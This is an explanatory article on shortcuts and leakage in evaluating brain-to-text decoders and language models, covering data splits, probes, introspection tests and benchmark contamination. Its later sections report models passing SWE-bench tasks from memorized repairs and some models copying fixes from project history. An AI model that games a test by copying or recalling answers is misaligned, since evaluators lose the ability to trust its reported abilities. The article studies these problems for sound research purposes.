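A retrieving decoder can get one of the two words right by picking a similar training sentence, but never both. Its word accuracy could reach 50% while it gets none of the eight sentences right. A decoder that recognizes each word separately with 70% accuracy would get about $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the sentences right. The two decoders differ by 20 percentage points in word accuracy but by about 49 in sentence accuracy, so the researchers need to report how often the whole combination is right. They should also choose subjects and verbs of similar duration that go together about equally well, so that neither timing nor the language model favours the right answer.

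### One dataset, three splits

Suppose four people each say 50 sentences 20 times, which gives 4,000 recordings. The researchers could divide them in three ways.

| Split | Training | Test | Best possible score for a retrieving decoder | Claim the test permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By repeat: 16 for training, 4 for testing | 3,200 | 800 | 100% | These four people can choose among these 50 sentences |
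| By participant: three for training, one for testing | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100% | A new person can choose among these 50 sentences |
| By sentence: 40 for training, 10 for testing | 3,200 | 800 | 0% | These four people can say new sentences |

The training and test sets are the same size in the first split as in the third, but a decoder that only retrieves sentences could get every test sentence right in the first and none in the third.

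To claim that a decoder works on new sentences from a new person, the researchers have to hold out both the person and the sentences at once. They train on three people saying 40 sentences, which is 2,400 recordings, and test on the fourth person saying the other ten, which is 200. They have to leave out the remaining 1,400, because each shares either its speaker or its text with the test set. Losing that many recordings is a problem when data is scarce, and it may be why many researchers hold out only the person or only the sentences.

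When researchers split the data by sentence, they should check that every word in the ten test sentences also occurs in the 40 training sentences. Otherwise, a failure could come from either the new word or the new sentence. They can repeat the experiment with a different ten sentences each time until they have tested all 50, which gives a more reliable average.

### Splitting by what people heard

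In listening experiments, the same stretch of audio can occur in dozens of recordings from different people and sessions. Xinyu Zhang and colleagues handle this with a stimulus-identity split. They give every window a key based on the audio rather than the listener, and put all windows with the same key on the same side of the split.

The 44% score in their audio-matching test comes from this split. On MEG recordings of people listening to Dutch, the network picked the right candidate out of 825 22% of the time, where chance is 0.12%. On a smaller EEG dataset, it was close to chance. In a separate test, they trained the network on earlier recording sessions and tested it on later ones to measure whether it still works at another time.

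The key needs to cover a stretch longer than one window. A three-second window that begins at the last word of a sentence also contains the brain's response to about the first nine words of the next sentence. If the first sentence is in the training set and the next is in the test set, part of the test recording ends up in training. The effect is probably small, because the window's label is the earlier word. Researchers can avoid the overlap by assigning whole chapters or sessions to either training or test, or by leaving a gap between the two sets. Jayalath and Parker Jones assigned whole sessions to training, validation or testing, and made sure that no audio appeared in more than one set.

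### A test without timing cues

A stimulus-identity split removes memorized text but leaves word timing in place. Chao Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a protocol that withholds all three timing cues they identified:

1. For words, they cut a three-second window every 1.5 seconds, regardless of where words begin, and the decoder has to name the word that the person was hearing at the window's centre. Neighbouring windows still overlap, but always by the same amount, so the overlap contains no information about the words.
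2. If a network processes several windows together, it always receives the same number of them, which hides the number of words in the sentence.
3. For sentences, they cut the recording into separate ten-second segments. The decoder has to produce the phonemes of all the speech in a segment, or nothing if the segment is silent.

They tested existing decoders in this way on three datasets, and trained each decoder a second time on noise. For single words, decoders trained on brain recordings did better than those trained on noise on LibriBrain, the MEG collection that includes the 80-hour listener, but the advantage was limited. The two differed little on the other datasets, the English story recordings used by NeuSpeech and an EEG dataset. For ten-second segments, the phoneme error rate was high for every decoder on every dataset, and training on brain recordings had no consistent advantage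 over training on noise.

LibriBrain has far more hours of data from a single person than the other two datasets, which could explain why only LibriBrain showed an advantage. Jayalath and Parker Jones also used LibriBrain when they found that a decoder could identify 9.5% of words from separate windows.

The recordings of the English stories may still contain useful information despite the failure on them, since Xinyu Zhang's team got its 44% from the same dataset, also with fixed windows and new audio. But that team's task was much easier than naming the word at an arbitrary moment. Their network only had to find a matching piece of sound, so it could use the rise and fall of the speaker's voice, and the researchers placed each window at a fixed position relative to a known word onset.

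### What the protocol costs an honest decoder

The protocol also makes the task harder for a decoder that uses no shortcut. In the audiobook recordings, a new word starts about every 0.28 seconds, so windows aligned to words give around 12,900 training examples per hour, while one window every 1.5 seconds gives at most 2,400. Since accuracy rises with the amount of data, losing four fifths of the examples could explain part of the drop.

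Fixed windows also change which words the decoder is trained on. A 0.6-second word has a 40% chance of covering the centre of a window, compared with about 7% for a 0.1-second word, so the shortest words are much rarer in the training data than in speech. The decoder also no longer receives the word's exact onset time. A 0.3-second word could have begun at any point in the 0.3 seconds before the centre. This uncertainty is a mild handicap compared with shifting each window by up to two seconds, because the response to the word always falls inside a fixed window.

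Zhang and colleagues discard any ten-second segment whose sentences belong to different sides of the split, which can waste a lot of data. Suppose each segment overlaps three sentences, and each sentence independently has an 80% chance of going to training and a 10% chance of going to the test set. Then $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of segments are usable for training, but only $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ for testing. Assigning whole chapters to one side of the split would avoid most of this loss.

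The protocol is also stricter than some devices require. A user who can press a button or move their eyes could mark the end of each sentence, as the participants in the inner speech study did. But the protocol still relies on the transcript, because Zhang and colleagues use it to leave out windows whose centre falls between words. A device would have to detect those silences itself.

It is probably best to report results from both this protocol and a test with known word onsets in which the decoder processes each window separately. A decoder that passes only the second test could still help someone who attempts one word at a time. If a decoder fails both, a high score with overlapping windows is no reason to think it reads words from the brain.

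### Twenty-one out of a hundred

RuxyTrace's inner speech decoder got 21 of 100 test sentences exactly right. If the researchers had drawn another 100 sentences of the same kind, they would probably have got a different number. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent items, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

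where $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.21$ and $n = 100$, it runs from about 14% to 30%. A perfect record is uncertain too. RuxyTrace's privacy lock stayed shut for all 33 recordings without the password, but a lock that opened wrongly 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing that.

Comparing two decoders on the same sentences requires counting the sentences that only one of them gets right. Suppose the first decoder gets 21 of 100 right and the second gets 28. If the second gets the same 21 and seven more, the chance of a result this one-sided would be $2 \times 0.5^7$, or 1.6%, if the decoders were equally good. If they share only seven correct sentences, the second alone gets 21 right and the first alone gets 14, and equally good decoders would show a gap at least that large about 31% of the time.

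The formula assumes that the items are independent, and repeats of a sentence aren't. *Generalizable spelling*, a study of a man with an implant, shows how easily a test looks larger than it is. In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, the participant spelled out 150 test sentences in real time, but these were 75 different sentences, each attempted twice. A sentence made of hard letters is likely to go wrong both times. If there are $m$ recordings of each sentence and the results for the same sentence have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of items is roughly

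$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 150 attempts are worth about 100 independent ones.

The problem is much worse in the split by sentence described above. Its 800 test recordings come from ten sentences, so $m$ is 80. Even with a correlation of 0.3, the recordings are equivalent to about 32 independent items. A decoder that gets half of them right would appear to have a margin of error of 3.5 points, but the true margin is about 17.

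Researchers can avoid having to guess the correlation by resampling whole sentences:

1. Draw sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Include every recording of each sentence drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Do this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

A claim about people in general also requires resampling participants, and four participants are too few for that to be reliable.

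A reported margin of error can also leave out the uncertainty from a small test set, which readers may assume it includes. Jayalath and Parker Jones report that their decoder SimpleB2T got 26.0% of the patient requests entirely right, plus or minus 2.5 points. That margin is the variation between five training runs on the same data. The uncertainty from testing on only 100 sentences is larger, with a range of about 18% to 35% by the Wilson formula.

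Researchers also have to choose a decoder's settings on data that are not in the test set. Suppose they try 20 settings on the 100 test sentences, and each has a true accuracy of 21%. If the results varied independently, the best would score 28% or 29% on average, and they would publish that score. Different settings tend to succeed on the same sentences, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice.

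Jayalath and Parker Jones used a separate set of 50 sentences to choose most settings, including how many candidate sentences the search keeps at each step. They chose 50 candidates, which gave a WER of 36.6% on the test sentences. Keeping 200 would have given 35.9%, so they evidently didn't choose the number by its test score. Xinyu Zhang's team went further. It used the English recordings to choose the settings of its method for combining windows, then applied them unchanged to the Dutch recordings.

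### Brain2Qwerty and new sentences

Meta's first typing decoder is a good example of one that passes a hard test. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 skilled typists in Spain, some with MEG, some with EEG and five with both. Each sentence appeared on a screen one word at a time, and after a 1.5-second pause the participant typed it from memory without seeing the letters. The decoder receives half a second of signal around each keystroke. A convolutional network processes each keystroke separately, a transformer revises the results for the whole sentence, and a language model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia adjusts the letters.

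All the participants typed the same 128 sentences, so a split by participant or by recording would have leaked the text of every test sentence into training. Lévy and colleagues instead split the sentences, with 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. To find near-duplicates, they represented each sentence by its words, giving rare words more weight, and measured the similarity of every pair on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept sentences with a similarity above 0.5 in the same set.

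The usual measure for typing is character error rate, which is word error rate calculated on letters. It averaged 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG in the 2025 preprint. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that the rate in the later journal version averaged 29% with MEG and was 18% for the best participant. The test sentences were new, so the decoder couldn't have retrieved them.

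Its mistakes also look like those of a decoder that composes. For the sentence "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks), the convolutional network alone produced "el gefedisio suiera noa riestii". The transformer turned this into "el geneficon cupera los riesgoo", and the language model corrected it. These errors affect single letters, whereas Makin's decoder replaced a whole sentence with a different fluent one. The wrong keys also tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard, which suggests that the decoder relies on brain activity that controls the fingers.

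Timing explains little of the result. In Jayalath and Parker Jones's control, the decoder identified 34.9% of characters from MEG but only 6.8% from synthetic signals. These are probably balanced accuracies, because the chance level of 3.45% is one in 29, the number of keys. That would explain why 34.9% is much lower than a character error rate of 29% suggests. Balanced accuracy gives rare letters like k and w as much weight as common ones like e and a, and Lévy and colleagues couldn't decode the rarest letters above chance.

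The test's most serious weakness is its size, about 13 sentences (a tenth of 128). Lévy and colleagues give a margin of 0.6 points for the average error rate of 32%, but that can't be the standard error across participants. With 19 people whose error rates range from 19% to 45%, the standard error would have to be at least 1 point. They probably calculated the margin over all test recordings, which counts each person's typing of the same sentence as a separate item. If the average error rate varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 12 points, 13 sentences would give a 95% interval of about 7 points either way.

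The sentences also have similar structures. All six that Lévy and colleagues print as their best examples start with an article and a noun, and end with a verb, an article and another noun. The decoder could learn from the training sentences where to expect "los" or "las". It did best on articles and similar words, with a character error rate of 17%. Lévy and colleagues attribute this to the words being short and common, but a predictable position would help too. A split based on shared rare words doesn't prevent the decoder from learning these positions.

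Finally, the test uses the same people as the training data and supplies the time of every keystroke, which also reveals the number of characters in each sentence. The result therefore supports the claim that MEG can decode new, simply built sentences from people the decoder was trained on, if something else detects their keystrokes.

### Words that were not in training

A held-out sentence can consist entirely of words that appear in the training sentences. Lévy and colleagues also tested their decoder on words that appeared in none of them, which few studies have done. They used the version without the language model, so the result doesn't depend on words learned from Wikipedia. The character error rate on these words was 68%. Always guessing the most common character would give an error rate of about 86%, so the decoder had some ability to spell new words.

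For comparison, the same version had an error rate of 38% on correctly typed characters overall. Lévy and colleagues point out that some of this gap comes from the words themselves, because a word missing from training is usually rare and may contain rare letters. But another of their results suggests the transformer has partly memorized words. The convolutional network handles each keystroke separately, so it can't recognize familiar words. Its error rate on correctly typed characters was 52%, much lower than the transformer version's 68% on new words. The transformer may pull an unfamiliar word towards one from its training data, as Makin's decoder pulled an unclear recording towards a known sentence.

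Running the convolutional network on the same new words would show why the error rate is high. If the network's error rate is below 68%, the transformer is adding errors. If it is higher, the words are simply hard to decode. The test also needs more words, since 13 sentences of about six words each can contain a few dozen new ones at most.

Decoders that output word embeddings could be tested on new words as well. A decoder trained on "cat" and "horse" might produce a vector close to "dog" even if its training data included no recordings for "dog". The candidate list would have to contain only words missing from training. Otherwise the decoder's bias toward training words would lower its score even if its vectors contained useful information about the new words.

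### Typing without keystroke times

The second version of Brain2Qwerty removes two of the first version's limitations. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses about 22,000 English sentences typed by Meta's nine volunteers. A 10 per cent test set would contain about 2,200 sentences, though they may not all be different. The decoder also finds the letters in a continuous recording without being given the keystroke times, so there are no aligned windows whose overlap could reveal the timing.

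The average WER was 39%, and 22% for the best participant. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* compares three versions of the system:

| Version | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% |
| Encoder and the simple language model of version 1 | 26% | 43% |
| Full system with Qwen3 | 31% | 39% |

The encoder's 55% word error rate (WER) is the most informative figure for brain decoding, because it means that almost half the words were right before any language model was involved. Adding Qwen3, a large language model, gets more words right but also more letters wrong. The encoder alone has a WER far above its character error rate because its letter errors are scattered, and one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. The two rates are much closer in the full system, so its remaining errors are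 mostly words or sentences that barely resemble the correct ones.

For the participant with the worst results, the system decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs". Qwen3 may have generated a new sentence or reproduced one from its training data. The team had fine-tuned it on the typed sentences, so it could have memorized them, unlike the Wikipedia model in version 1. Searching the training data for the output would show which explanation is right.

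The split matters more for this version than for the first. Neither the abstract nor Meta's announcement specifies how the team divided the sentences. Given its care with version 1, the team probably split the data by sentence, and the encoder's scattered letter errors are hard to explain by retrieval. But the split affects how to interpret another result. According to *Text Without Typing*, a report on the system, training on all nine people instead of just one lowered the median WER from 66.5% to 47.8%. If the nine typed some of the same sentences and the split was by recording, the other eight people's data would include the text of test sentences, and part of this gain would be leakage. If the split was by sentence, the gain would show that people's brain activity during typing has a lot in common.

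The team also had three AI agents change the code and run experiments on their own to lower the error rate. The Decoder reports that some of these changes helped all nine participants. Agents can try far more settings than a person would, so it is more important that they never receive the test score. Engineers chose the final settings, but this protects the result only if they too relied on data separate from the test set.

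If a decoder is meant for people who can't speak or move, the most important test is whether it works without actual typing. All participants in both studies were healthy and typed with their fingers. Mantegna and colleagues see no clear way for patients who can't move their fingers to use a typing decoder. Lévy and colleagues suggest having people imagine typing, or building a decoder that works on new people without training on them. The first approach would need a test on imagined keystrokes, and the second would need a test on new participants typing sentences that were not in the training data.

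## The same errors in evaluating language models

Researchers also train small decoders to read the internal states of language models. An internal state is the vector of several thousand numbers that a layer of the model computes for each token. These states are much easier to record than brain activity because a computer can copy them exactly and produce as many as researchers want. But a decoder can still use shortcuts, and so can the language model itself when researchers test it.

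### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small network that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a language model's internal state. Even if a probe labels 97% of words correctly, that doesn't show that the model represents grammar. The state also encodes which word it belongs to, so the probe could have memorized that "water" is usually a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorize:

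1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it fixed, so that "water" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs.
2. Train the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the same states.
3. Test it on new sentences and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

The difference is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

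Each word has to keep the same label in every sentence. If each occurrence of "water" had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences, and the control would be uninformative. Similarly, false labels assigned by block exposed drift in EEG because they preserved the pattern the classifier could exploit.

Suppose a test has 1,000 words, of which 950 also occur in the training data, and four equally common labels. A probe that only memorizes each word's most common label might get 900 of the 950 familiar words right. It guesses the other 50 and gets a quarter of them right, for a total of about 91%. On the control task, each word has one random label, so the memorizing probe gets all 950 familiar words right plus a quarter of the rest, or 96%. Its selectivity is −5 points. A probe that reads grammar from the state but can't identify the word might score 97% on the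 real labels and about 25% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 72 points.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, didn't reliably help. That makes sense, because a memorized label also works in new sentences that contain the same word.

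Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to identify each word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for the task is a pure memorizer. The control task therefore shows what a probe could do with a shortcut, but not what the probe did on the real task. Retraining a brain decoder on noise has the same limitation.

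*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although other experiments had indicated the opposite. A high score on random labels also depends on the model's states, which must encode which word is which, so selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same states.

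The random labels also have to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly without that reasoning. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage that position gives. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they must be using something besides position.

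### Turning internal states into text

A probe can output only the labels its designers give it. Newer methods insert a state into a language model and have the model describe it in words. The RuxyTrace decoder has the same structure but takes brain recordings instead of states.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two such methods. Patchscopes inserts a single state into a model with no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts all the states from one layer into a model trained to answer questions about them. In a typical test, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the reader model receives the resulting states and is asked for the country's currency. As a baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, with no states.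 The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

The baseline does at least as well as both readers, so the benchmark doesn't require any information that exists only inside the target model. The readers still need the states to identify which country the text is about, because they never receive the text itself. A noise control would probably have made their scores collapse. But once a reader has identified the United States, it can supply "dollar" from its own memory.

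To test this explanation, Millicent Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the states. They gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which answered the questions without seeing any states. When the reconstruction used all the states from one layer, the language model's accuracy averaged 64%, the same as LIT's.

They then trained the target model on biographies of invented people, giving each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. The readers had not been trained on these people. When the attributes fitted the names, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every attribute, although the target model had learned the facts.

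A reader that guesses from the sound of a name would produce this pattern. The zero is harder to interpret, because the states may not have contained the attributes in a readable form. A model can store someone's favourite food without retrieving it every time the name appears. In a later version with 200 invented people and at most ten options per attribute, even a probe trained directly on the states averaged only 25%.

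The reverse experiment is better evidence. The reader had learned about the invented people and the target model hadn't, so a reader that reported only information from the target model should have found nothing. LIT still averaged 27%, compared with 24% when the target model had also learned the facts, so the target model's knowledge seems to have made no difference. Patchscopes scored between 24% and 50% in the reverse experiment, but this is weaker evidence because its answer counts as correct if any of its outputs, one for each layer of the reader, contains the right word. Guessing at random among ten options would produce at least one correct answer in 32 tries about 97% of the time.

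### Adapters trained on labelled vectors

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter between the state and the prompt. The simplest version multiplies the state $h$ by a number $\alpha$ and adds a fixed vector $b$:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, this has 4,097 adjustable parameters. The training data are vectors paired with descriptions. Some vectors come from prompts such as "Tell me about bananas", and others represent features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program has found in the model's states.

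For features, the vector $b$ accounted for about 85% of the improvement in validation loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct descriptions of features left out of training. This vector is the same for every input, so it can't contain any information about the state. It mainly teaches the model what a description normally looks like. When the researchers replaced the state with zeros, the adapters still produced fluent, specific descriptions, although there was nothing to describe. The adapter trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", and an adapter trained on features produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives".

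Pepper and colleagues separated format from content by training an adapter on descriptions in capital letters. When they scaled the state down, so that the fixed vector $b$ dominated, every output was in capitals but few were accurate. At an intermediate scale, 80% were in capitals and accuracy was highest. When they scaled the state up, almost none were in capitals and accuracy fell. Apparently $b$ supplies the style and the state supplies the subject.

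The 85% therefore doesn't mean that the adapter ignores the state. On new Wikipedia topics, the simple adapter's description matched the right one of about 50,000 topics 79.4% of the time, whereas $b$ alone would produce the same topic every time. But the prompts behind these vectors named the topic, so most of this result could come from reading back the input.

A larger adapter with 16.8 million parameters scored even higher on Wikipedia topics, at 93.7%. On features, it fitted its training descriptions far better than new ones, and Pepper and colleagues compare it to a lookup table. The features vary in thousands of independent directions, but most of the variation in the topic vectors lies in about 200, so the adapter has less room to memorize the topics.

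The researchers also tested the adapter's feature descriptions without comparing them to reference descriptions. They had a language model write texts that fit each description, then checked whether the feature became active when the model read them. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the feature became active for 69.7% of the texts based on the adapter's descriptions, compared with 50.0% for those based on the training descriptions. An adapter that only imitated the training descriptions would be unlikely to beat them.

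The most ambitious test looked for reasoning steps that the model doesn't state. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues read Llama's internal states at every layer and position for 500 such questions. With a trained adapter, the missing name appeared in at least one reading for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% without the adapter.

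That 91.0% comes from many attempts, and among questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the name. Millicent Li's objection also applies. The researchers chose questions for which the model could name the author when asked, so the reader might recover "the author of The Republic" from the state and work out "Plato" by itself. Linear probes, which have no general knowledge, found the name for 85.6% of the questions. This makes it more likely that the states represent Plato, although a probe could also succeed if vectors for books and their authors are similar.

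### Asking a model about its own states

Some researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "trumpets", to a model's states and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. If the model becomes more likely to say yes, that looks like introspection.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and added a control. At the same settings, they asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For each question they measured how far the injection moved the model towards yes:

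$$\Delta = \big[\ell(\text{yes}) - \ell(\text{no})\big]_{\text{injected}} - \big[\ell(\text{yes}) - \ell(\text{no})\big]_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a word, before conversion to a probability. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The average difference between them was −0.006, with a margin of 0.033, so the injection made "yes" more likely whatever the question.

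A shift of 2 multiplies the odds of yes by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which turns odds of 1 to 100 into about 1 to 14, so the model may still have sometimes answered no. But an experimenter who counted yes answers only for the question about injected thoughts would see an increase and might mistake it for detection. According to Hahami and colleagues, Lindsey had used similar control questions on the much larger Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers, so the fault may be limited to small models.

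The researchers replaced the yes-or-no question with one that a model can't answer above chance through a general bias. The model read several sentences, one of which had the vector injected into it, and had to say which one. They injected each sentence in turn, so always choosing the first would give only chance accuracy. Chance was 20%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached about 65% and the 8-billion-parameter one about 88%.

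Those are the best results over many layers and strengths, so they are somewhat inflated. In a version with ten sentences, where chance is 10%, the larger model averaged 16.8% over all settings. Some settings are bound to be too weak or too strong, so this average probably understates the model's ability.

Training on the sentence task raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, where average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But chance on that task is 50%, so on average the trained model did little better than guessing. It was right every time at the best settings, so some of the training transferred, but the effect depends heavily on the settings.

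*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) handles the settings more carefully, choosing the layer and strength on separate data and testing on new concepts and tokens. In a control where the text contained the concept's name but nothing was injected, the model usually failed to find the position, so a conspicuous word isn't enough for the model to locate it. But a model can find an altered position without knowing what the alteration means, just as a brain decoder can detect that someone is speaking without recognizing a word.

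### Benchmark answers in the training data

A language model can also take a shortcut on benchmark questions, because the huge amount of internet text it was trained on may include the questions and their solutions. This is text leakage, which language model researchers call contamination.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and letting them continue. They counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word and how often it reached the right answer.

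| Model and benchmark | Rest of the problem reproduced | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

MATH-500 is an older public set of 500 problems, while the version of LiveMathBench tested came out after Qwen2.5. Given only the first 40% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given the same share of a problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It restored the missing condition, that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Given the same opening, Llama invented a different question about divisors.

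This is very strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's training data. It doesn't prove that Qwen needs memory to solve them, since it could have memorized a question and still compute the answer. Changing the question would help to distinguish these possibilities. The answer is the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1, which is 7. Replacing 24 with 36 changes the answer to 8, but a model that relied on the memorized answer would still output 7.

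The leak could explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor answers that earn a reward, raised Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Earlier researchers had found this, and Wu and colleagues confirmed it. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so they work like a noise control for training.

There are two proposed explanations for why Qwen's score rose with random rewards. One is that Qwen was learning the expected answer format, which had held its initial score down. The other is based on the training method's limit on how far a token's probability can move. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.85 has bounds of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper bound never applies, and on average random rewards push the token's probability up. A token at 0.5 has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, both within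 reach, so the effects largely cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs that the model was already very likely to produce, including memorized solutions.

For a clean test, they generated arithmetic problems at random. Five-step problems combine six numbers, and even with plain whole numbers from 0 to 100 there are

$$101^6 \times 4^5 \approx 10^{15}$$

possibilities, so almost none of them can have been in the training data. On these problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random ones gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

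Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical skill, explains the gains from random rewards. That is plausible, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. One uses competition mathematics and the other uses long arithmetic, where the answers were long decimals and the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses. New competition problems with the original scoring would be a closer comparison.

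### Coding tasks with published solutions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs from 12 public projects. A model has to fix the code, and automated tests check the fix. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are public too.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests rejected correct fixes, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned.

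If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most $418/500 = 83.6\%$. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning cited from memory the software version that had introduced it. A faulty test lowers the score of a model that works from the description, but a model that has memorized the original repair can still pass.

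To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description in some cases. GPT-5 had access to the correct repair and could have revealed parts of it in its questions, much as teacher forcing supplies the correct previous words, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such hints. The published examples show that contamination exists, but not how many points it adds to a model's score.

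The research organization Epoch AI now labels the benchmark SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page of the same name, which describes how it runs the benchmark. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project history that came after each fault, so a model can't look up the repair during the test. These steps don't stop a model from using a repair it memorized in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the project history.

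Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful because the gap between it and the overall score would show how much the suspect tasks affect the overall score.

### Removing the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow an even simpler test, which is to delete the question and show the model only the answer options. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 items right this way, with four options each. Guessing would give 25. If the options give away the answers to $k$ items and the model guesses the rest, then

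$$k + 0.25\,(100 - k) = 40$$

and $k$ is 20. One could then drop the 40 items that the model got right without the question and score it on the other 60. This discards about 20 fair items but removes most of those that the options give away.

A model may score well on a multiple-choice test without seeing the questions for several reasons. The correct option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others, or the model may remember the whole item. The model may also infer the question from the options. For example, if they are Paris, Lyon, Nice and Lille, the question is probably about the capital of France. Rewriting the wrong options would help distinguish these explanations, because it removes clues in the wording and makes the item harder to recognize.

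### Where the comparison with brain decoding holds

In both fields, removing part of the input can show whether a system needs it. A brain decoder that scores well on noise, a language model that solves a problem from half its text, and one that answers a multiple-choice question from the options alone have all answered without information the test was supposed to require. Both fields can also test for memorization with new items. MATH-500 resembles a test on held-out repeats, while randomly generated arithmetic resembles a test on held-out sentences.

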